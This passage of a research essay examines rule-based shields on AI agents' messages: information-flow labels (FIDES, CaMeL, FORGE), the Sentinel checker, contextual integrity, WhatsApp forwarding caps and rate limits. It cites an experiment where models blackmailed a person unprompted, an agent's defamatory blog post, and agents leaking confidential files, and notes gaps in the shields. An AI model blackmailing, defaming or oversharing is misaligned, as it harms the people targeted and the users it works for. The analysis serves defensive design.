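FIDES also does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent emails a recruiter only if a confidential file lists a vacancy. Even if the email contains only a greeting, the recruiter learns about the vacancy from receiving it. Costa and colleagues say preventing this would be too restrictive, since the agent could then hardly contact anyone after reading a confidential file.

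CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). It should have the same gap, because some model still has to read an attacker's text to summarise it. Tiffany and colleagues note that CaMeL supports only single-turn tasks because it fixes the whole plan in advance. They add that systems like FIDES assume the agent behaves well unless untrusted data misleads it. This assumption fails for an agent that threatens someone on its own initiative, as the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment did.

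Strict labels can also prevent much useful work. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) applied FIDES's rules to an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. The agent completed 32.2% of the harmless tasks, compared with 79.0% without any rules. With rules that checked where each argument of a call came from, it completed 57.3%. Both sets of rules reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to about 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, whose own planner hides untrusted text partly to avoid blocking so many tasks.

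### A reply about the owner's week

Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One of their demonstrations uses OpenClaw, the program on which MJ Rathbun ran. They divided a personal assistant into four agents, one each for the owner's private life, manager, project team and client. Each agent may ask questions only of certain others, and the rules permit four of the twelve possible pairings of asker and recipient.

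In the demonstration, the manager's agent asks the private agent whether the owner is free for a meeting this week. The rules permit the question. The private agent's first draft reply lists doctor's appointments on Tuesday and Wednesday and dinner with the owner's parents on Thursday, and mentions stress about a failed client pitch.

FORGE then applies a semantic predicate, using a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for the owner's absence instead of only times. The model finds several reasons, and FORGE sends the draft back. The private agent receives only the rejected draft and an explanation of what was wrong, so when it rewrites the reply it can remove details but cannot look up new ones. The final reply gives the times when the owner is unavailable and adds that Friday afternoon is open.

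The manager was a permitted recipient throughout, so a rule about recipients would have had to either pass the first draft or block both drafts. A response template with slots for free times, filled from the calendar, would remove the need for judgment, but the private agent could then only answer questions about free times.

Another rule in the same demonstration requires no semantic judgment. If the client's agent asks about an unreleased product, FORGE blocks every reply from the project agent until a vice-president has approved sharing. Rewording a reply cannot get around this. But before approval, the rule also blocks harmless replies, such as one about a meeting time, and after approval it places no limit on what the project agent tells the client.

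Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their structural rules always give the same answer for the same input but "cannot express content-level policies", and that the language model can miss a cleverly worded reference to a doctor's appointment. They have not measured how often the model misses such references when someone is trying to deceive it.

### A restricted file in the onboarding folder

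Reading a text can also be the wrong way to find a harm. Suppose a new engineer is about to start, and a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with David Liu. The folder contains an employee handbook, instructions for setting up software and a file called Team Reference Sheet. HR has put that last file there temporarily. It contains guidance on job levels and pay that only HR and management may read. Neither the file's name nor the folder listing indicates this, so the agent shares all three files.

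The example comes from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), by Wu and Gong of Atlassian, an office software company. The paper's test set, PhantomPolicy, has 120 cases. In 60 of them, the obvious way to carry out the user's request breaks a company rule, and in the other 60 a similar request is harmless. The users all mean well, and no case involves an attacker. The facts that decide each case, such as whether a lawyer still works for the company, are in the company's records but not in anything the agent receives.

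Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each worked through all 120 cases, and people reviewed the 600 resulting records. Depending on the model, the agents broke the rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. They had instructions to be proactive and "just get things done", which probably made violations more likely.

Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the instructions, but not the facts needed to apply them. The share of risky cases that ended in a violation fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. The new share ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model. The agents were still guessing which files and people the rules applied to.

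Wu and Gong also ran two checkers on the records from the first experiment. One is a filter that searches text for sums of money, small percentages and words such as "salary" or "incident". The other, Sentinel, has access to the company's records on documents and contacts.

| Checker | Records classified correctly | Violations caught | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 68.8% | 40.1% | 96.1% |
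| Sentinel | 93.0% | 87.8% | 98.2% |

The filter is deliberately simple, and Wu and Gong do not present it as a match for commercial products. A language model would probably recognise more confidential material. But no checker that reads only the text can get every case right. The Team Reference Sheet is the same file whether the agent sends it to David Liu or to the head of HR, so, as with the pharmacy's dosing instruction, the text alone does not show whether sending it does harm.

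### How Sentinel uses the records

Sentinel stores the company's contacts, documents, projects and groups as a network of linked entries. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel adds it to a temporary copy of the network and checks seven rules. For example, the recipient must still be active, and an internal document must not reach an outsider. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

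Suppose the agent reads an overview written for partners and then an internal quarterly report, and the user asks it to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for a partner company. Reading either document is harmless. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel adds a link from each document to Tom. The link from the overview breaks no rule, but the link from the quarterly report does, so Sentinel blocks the email.

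Sentinel adds a link for every document the agent has read in the session, whatever the email contains, so after reading the report the agent could not email Tom even to confirm lunch. To let that email through, Sentinel would have to make a semantic judgment that it contains nothing from the report, even in other words.

The opposite problem arises when the user types a confidential figure into the chat. The agent has not opened a file, so there is no document to link to Tom. In these cases Sentinel does search the text of the email for dollar amounts and percentages from confidential documents. But if the agent writes "a little over four million" instead of "$4.2 million", the search finds nothing. Wu and Gong accept that catching such leaks requires analyzing the content.

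Sentinel scored 93.0% under favourable conditions. Wu and Gong designed both the test and the checker, and Sentinel has a rule for each of the test's eight kinds of violation. They also gave Sentinel every fact it needed. They describe the result, fairly, as evidence that such violations can be detected, but the result does not predict how well Sentinel would work in another company.

Real records have gaps, and Wu and Gong ran a separate test of how gaps affect Sentinel's ability to detect violations. Sentinel caught every violation when its records were complete, 86.8% on average when a random tenth of the entries were missing, and 51.6% when half were missing. When they removed the labels that distinguish internal documents and contacts from external ones, it caught only 40%. A company that wants to rely on recipient rules therefore has to keep its lists of people and documents up to date,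 which takes a lot of work but doesn't require a theory of meaning.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why recipients matter so much in these cases. On this view, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the context in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient expects a specialist to share a diagnosis with the family doctor but not with the patient's employer.

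*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five features that describe such a flow:

- the data subject, here the patient
- the sender, here the specialist
- the recipient, who is the family doctor or the employer
- the type of information, here a diagnosis
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes on, such as the patient's consent

A flow respects contextual integrity only if all five features fit the norms. Changing only the recipient of a diagnosis, from the doctor to the employer, is enough to violate them. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate office software. To succeed, an agent must share some information and withhold other information that does not suit the context, so an agent that shared nothing would fail.

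This way of describing privacy suits formal rules. *Privacy Conductor* cites earlier work that expressed norms from legislation in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. A designer could therefore build a shield from the norms that are safety rules. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes checking the sender, recipient, task and data labels each time information passes from one program to another.

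But somebody still has to supply the norms. Legislation covers only some of them, and researchers have used surveys to learn what people consider appropriate in other situations. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that developers often reduce contextual integrity to a fixed list of sensitive facts or a set of company rules. It cites Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who argue that contextual integrity is a social theory that algorithms alone cannot put into practice.

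Metadata also supply some of the five features more readily than others. An email's header gives the sender and the recipient, and a database may record the patient's consent. The type of information is easy to determine when the agent forwards a file labelled "diagnosis". But when the agent writes its own text, a person or a model usually has to read it to find out whether it contains a diagnosis.

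Even reading a message may not be enough to tell whether it violates privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which agents violate privacy. An agent can reveal a protected fact or more detail than the task requires, share information with too wide an audience, or leave out the fact but give enough context for the recipient to deduce it. Suppose an agent tells a manager only that an employee is unavailable on Tuesdays from three to four. Most managers would learn nothing more, but one who once drove the employee to a therapist at that hour could work out the reason. A recipient rule can prevent the second kind of violation without any check of the message's content. The third kind depends on what the recipient already knows, as with the reader who lacked only one part of a dangerous procedure.

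### What a permitted recipient can be told

Recipient rules work best when the harm is that the wrong person learns something. They can keep a salary table from an engineer or a patient's record from a stranger, however the agent words its message. As *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* notes, controlling only an agent's connections can keep it from reaching an unapproved destination "but not from oversharing with an approved one". Labels on the data help prevent oversharing if they are accurate.

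Rules on recipients do not help when the recipient is entitled to all the information in a message. In the blackmail experiment, the harm came from the agent's demand, and Kyle already knew about his affair. If the agent learned of the affair from Kyle's own correspondence, a rule like FIDES's would include him among the permitted readers and so let the agent mention it to him.

A false accusation may have no confidential source, so no document's label could stop it. For example, an agent might invent a theft by Priya and email her manager about it. Marking certain recipients as risky would not solve the problem either, because a threat does harm when its target reads it, while defamation does harm when other people read it.

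Rules that depend on the task can still prevent some of these messages. If a user asks the agent only to summarise an inbox, Sapien's policy should not permit emails to Kyle, so the blackmail email would not go out. This is an advantage over a rule that merely lists Kyle as a colleague. The shield does not have to detect the threat, because it can block the email on the grounds that nobody asked for one to Kyle.

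The advantage disappears when sending the message is part of the task. MJ Rathbun had instructions to blog often about its work, so a policy based on them would probably have permitted the post about Shambaugh. A vague request has a similar effect. Tiffany and colleagues warn that Sapien writes a broad policy for a request such as "handle my inbox". If Kyle has written to the user, that policy would probably have to let the agent reply to him.

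## Limits on channel and audience size: WhatsApp forwarding

When recipient rules fail, a designer can still limit how many people an agent's messages reach. This allows some harm but limits how much.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has limited its human users in this way since 2018. It encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them. Meta therefore cannot run a classifier on messages in transit, and has restricted forwarding instead.

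### From twenty chats to one

In 2018 mobs in India killed people over false rumours about child kidnappers that had spread on WhatsApp. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) puts the number of deaths at more than two dozen. That July, WhatsApp began to limit forwarding to five chats at once in India and 20 elsewhere (Fortune, 2018). People in India forwarded more messages, photos and videos than people in any other country, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). The company extended the limit of five to everyone in January 2019.

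In April 2020, Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) announced a stricter rule. Users can forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times.

The app can enforce this without reading the message. According to WABetaInfo, a website that follows WhatsApp's test versions, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward and does not record who sent the message. When the counter reaches five, the app marks the message with a double arrow and applies the stricter limit. In the terms used for shields, the counter acts as a content-blind labelling function with six letters: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more.

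Meta reported that the earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. Later in April 2020, a WhatsApp spokesperson told NDTV that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% since the stricter rule. NDTV noted that fewer forwards do not directly mean less misinformation. Part of the fall also follows automatically from the limit. If everyone who used to send such a message to five chats now sent it to one, the number would drop by 80%, regardless of the messages' content.

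The limits of five and one still apply in 2026. In 2022 WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* described a further rule in test versions that lets users send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time. Liu and colleagues, writing later, still give the limit as five groups until a message has been forwarded multiple times. All these rules restrict a single act of forwarding, so a persistent user can forward the message again to more chats.

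### Why a cap can stop a chain

A simplified example shows why a small change in the cap can have a large effect. Suppose each person who receives a message passes it on with probability 0.1, and everyone who passes it on does so once, to as many new people as the cap allows. The growth factor is the average number of new sharers each sharer creates. It is 20 × 0.1 = 2 with a cap of 20, and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 with a cap of 5.

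| | Cap of 20 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expected new readers in round 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Expected new readers in round 5 | 320 | 0.3 |
| Expected readers after ten rounds | 20,460 | 10 |

A cap one quarter the size makes the expected audience after ten rounds about 2,000 times smaller. Every chain eventually dies out if the growth factor is below 1. If the factor is above 1, a chain may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it runs out of new readers.

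Whether a forwarding cap stops a message depends on how tempting the message is. A cap of 5 stops only messages that fewer than one reader in five would pass on. If readers pass on an alarming rumour with probability 0.3, the growth factor is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the rumour spreads despite the cap.

Groups weaken the cap further, because it limits the number of chats and not the number of readers. Suppose every chat is a group of 100 people, and each member forwards the message to five other groups with probability 0.01. The growth factor is then 100 × 0.01 × 5 = 5, even though each person is ten times less likely to forward the message than in the first example.

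In 2019 a group could have 256 members, so forwarding a message once could reach at most 5 × 256 = 1,280 people. WhatsApp is now raising the maximum from 1,024 to 1,500, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Group Chat Limit Increased From 1,024 To 1,500 Members* (2026). Five full groups would contain 7,500 people, almost six times as many as in 2019, under the same cap of five chats.

### Simulated rumours and real ones

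Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the forwarding caps on networks that include groups. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. In the simulation, one user starts a rumour, and anyone who decides to share it can send it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. Every member of those groups may then share it too.

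The low limits delayed the rumour by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the limit of 256, but a sufficiently viral rumour still reached the whole network. In a version of the simulation that used the real intervals between posts of the same image, 60% of the Indian users saw the rumour within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five.

This result is pessimistic partly because the basic model assumes that nobody ever loses interest, which gives even a slow rumour unlimited time to spread. In the data, about 80% of the images circulated for two days or less, so Melo and colleagues also modelled rumours with a limited lifetime. With a forwarding cap of five, a rumour reached more than half the users if it lasted at least 100 rounds. Delaying a rumour can therefore protect people only if interest in it fades before it reaches them.

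The public groups in this simulation consist mostly of strangers, but most WhatsApp conversations are private. Liu and colleagues studied mainly private groups, using messages that 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from 5,953 groups. The messages date from October 2023 to June 2024, when the caps had been in force for years.

The sample included only a small fraction of all groups, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate the shape of the full chains. They modelled each chain as a tree in which every group passes the message to *b* others. For misinformation, *b* was about 3.7 and the chain lasted about five steps. For hate speech and propaganda, *b* was about 3.8, and for unlabelled messages it was 2.85. All of these values are far above the 0.5 in the simplified example. But the calculation left out messages that appeared in only one group, so the estimates apply only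 to chains that had already started to spread. The study also has no comparison with the period before the caps, when the numbers may have been higher.

An earlier version of *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* estimates from the trees that an average piece of misinformation reached about 102,000 people, against 17,000 for a normal message. These figures are rough because the method multiplies the number of groups by their average size, which counts a person in two groups twice. They still suggest that a rumour can reach a large audience under the current rules.

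Harmful messages also spread further than harmless ones, so the forwarding counter might be a useful label. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker assess 2,019 messages that had reached the counter's highest value. Of the 1,777 for which the paper reports categories, 628 were misinformation, hate speech or propaganda. The other 1,149 were advertisements, greetings, news, religious messages and the like. A shield that blocked every message at this value would have stopped almost two harmless messages for each harmful one. Nobody labelled the messages with lower values, so the number of harmful ones it would have missed is unknown.

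The counter tracks each copy separately, so people can also get around it by saving a video and uploading it again, which starts the count from zero. *Don’t Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil and found the limits easy to circumvent. Of the duplicates of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the flag, though some of these may have had a low count because they arrived through short chains.

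### Which harms need an audience

Even a cap that nobody could circumvent would help only with harms that grow with the number of readers.

| Harm | Smallest audience that is enough | Effect of more readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | often a crowd | harm grows roughly in proportion |
| Defamation | one, such as an employer | more harm, depending on who they are |
| Threat | the target | little |
| Hazardous instructions | one capable reader | a better chance of reaching such a reader |

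Halving a rumour's audience roughly halves the harm, and sometimes reduces it by more. A mob needs several people in the same place who believe the same story, so a rumour that reaches only two people there may cause no violence. The persuasion experiments showed that manipulation can succeed with a single reader, but changing an election result that way takes many conversations.

The harm from defamation depends more on who reads it than on how many people do. The false accusation against Priya might harm her less if a thousand strangers in another country read it than if only her manager did.

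Capping the audience reduces the risk from hazardous instructions in some cases but not others. Suppose one person in 100,000 is able and willing to carry them out. If the instructions reach 100,000 random people, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 63%. With 1,000 random readers, it is about 1%. But a cap would not help if the only reader is the person who asked the agent for the instructions.

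### Ten thousand separate emails

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 people the same rumour in separate, differently worded emails. Each email has one reader and nobody forwards it, so a forwarding counter would stay at zero. A person who spent two minutes on each email would need 333 hours, and that time used to provide some protection. A language model removes that protection, so a limit has to apply to how many messages each sender sends in a given period instead of how many people read each message.

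A finite automaton can enforce a limit of 50 emails a day. It needs 51 states, one for each number from 0 to 50, and two letters, "email" and "midnight". Each email moves it up one state, it blocks further emails at 50, and midnight returns it to 0. An agent could still send 50 emails just before midnight and 50 just after. To prevent that, the shield can store the times of the last 50 emails and block a new one unless the oldest of them is at least 24 hours old. If it records times to the minute, the number of states is large but finite.

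Meta's *Messaging Limits* applies a rule of this kind to businesses on WhatsApp. It caps the number of different people a business can contact in any 24 hours, not counting those it is answering in customer service conversations. A new business starts at 250, and its limit can rise to 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and then be removed. After the first increase, a business qualifies for the next one if its messages are high quality and it has used at least half its current limit in the past week. This suits an honest, growing business, but an agent that behaves well for a while can earn a higher limit that it could later misuse.

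Such a counter also depends on who counts as one sender. Until October 2025, Meta counted each phone number separately, so a business with ten numbers had ten limits. According to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, all numbers in a company's account now share one limit. A company that runs 20 agents must also choose between separate limits and a shared one, since 20 separate limits of 50 emails a day permit 1,000 emails a day in total.

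A limit on how many messages a person receives works even if the senders are unrelated. Meta's *Per-user marketing template message limits* explains that WhatsApp may restrict how many marketing messages a user receives from all businesses combined. Such a limit would protect someone from 100 agents that each send one advertisement, but it wouldn't protect 100 people who each receive one threat.

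WhatsApp has also experimented with a monthly cap that counts only unanswered messages. Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients* describes a trial in which every message, including repeated messages to one person, counts until the recipient replies. Such a cap might have slowed Billy Counterman, since the singer never answered him. But a reply is weak evidence that a message was welcome. If Kyle answers the blackmail email by begging the agent to keep quiet, the threat stops counting towards the agent's cap.

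A cap on the number of messages holds even for a hostile agent. If no message does more than *h* units of harm, a cap of *N* messages limits the total harm to *N* × *h*. But *h* cannot be determined from metadata. For advertisements, *h* may be a few seconds of a reader's time, so 50 unwanted ones a day are tolerable. For the pharmacy's agent, any of the 50 emails could specify a fatal dose.

The same limit blocks harmless messages once the agent reaches it. If the pharmacy has to warn 400 patients about a recalled drug, a limit of 50 emails a day spreads the warning over eight days. Someone could raise the limit, but only after deciding that the emails are about a recall.

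### Drafts, internal messages and public posts

A designer can also set different rules for different channels. A simple alphabet would have three letters, one each for private drafts that only the user reads, internal messages to colleagues, and public posts. The shield could permit all drafts, limit the number of internal messages, and hold public posts until a person approves them.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses both channel and audience size to decide which services have extra duties. The duties apply to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. WhatsApp's Channels feature, which broadcasts updates to a wide audience, had 51.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). The European Commission therefore applies the duties to Channels but not to private messaging, according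 to its *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), although a private group can have more than a thousand members.

A program can check the threshold by counting users. But above the threshold, Meta has to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and electoral manipulation, which requires someone to consider what the posts mean.

An agent's three channels are also only a rough guide to how dangerous a message is. The email about Priya would go out as an internal message, and a draft is safe only if the user reads it before sending it. If a person reviews a public post such as MJ Rathbun's, that person still has to judge what it means.

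Review also takes time. If a company's agents write 200 public posts a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, reviewing them takes six hours and 40 minutes, almost a full working day. Two minutes would be too short for a text like MJ Rathbun's, whose 1,100 words take more than four and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 200 posts of that length would take over 15 hours, not including time to ask the maintainers why they had closed the request.

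At two minutes each, the 2,019 messages that the fact-checker reviewed for Liu and colleagues would have taken 67 hours. Liu and colleagues call such work "very tedious and time consuming" and say that it requires experts and does not scale well, though they had labelled only the most forwarded messages from three months. This evidence covers only the effort of review, but accuracy may well decline towards the end of a long queue. If two of the 200 daily posts were harmful, a reviewer who consistently caught nine out of ten harmful posts would still miss one every five days on average.

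Limiting audience size can shorten the review queue. In *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which collected donated messages in India and Brazil, only about 1% of messages had been forwarded five times or more. Unlike WhatsApp, a company that runs agents can read what they write. It could publish each post to a small audience, pause it when it starts to spread, and have a person review it before it goes further. Melo and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2019, to temporarily restrict the spread of suspect content. If 1% of the 200 posts reached that point, the reviewer would have two to read each day and could spend an hour on each. This could work well for rumours, which do most of their harm after they spread, but less well for threats, which have usually done their harm by the time anyone forwards them.
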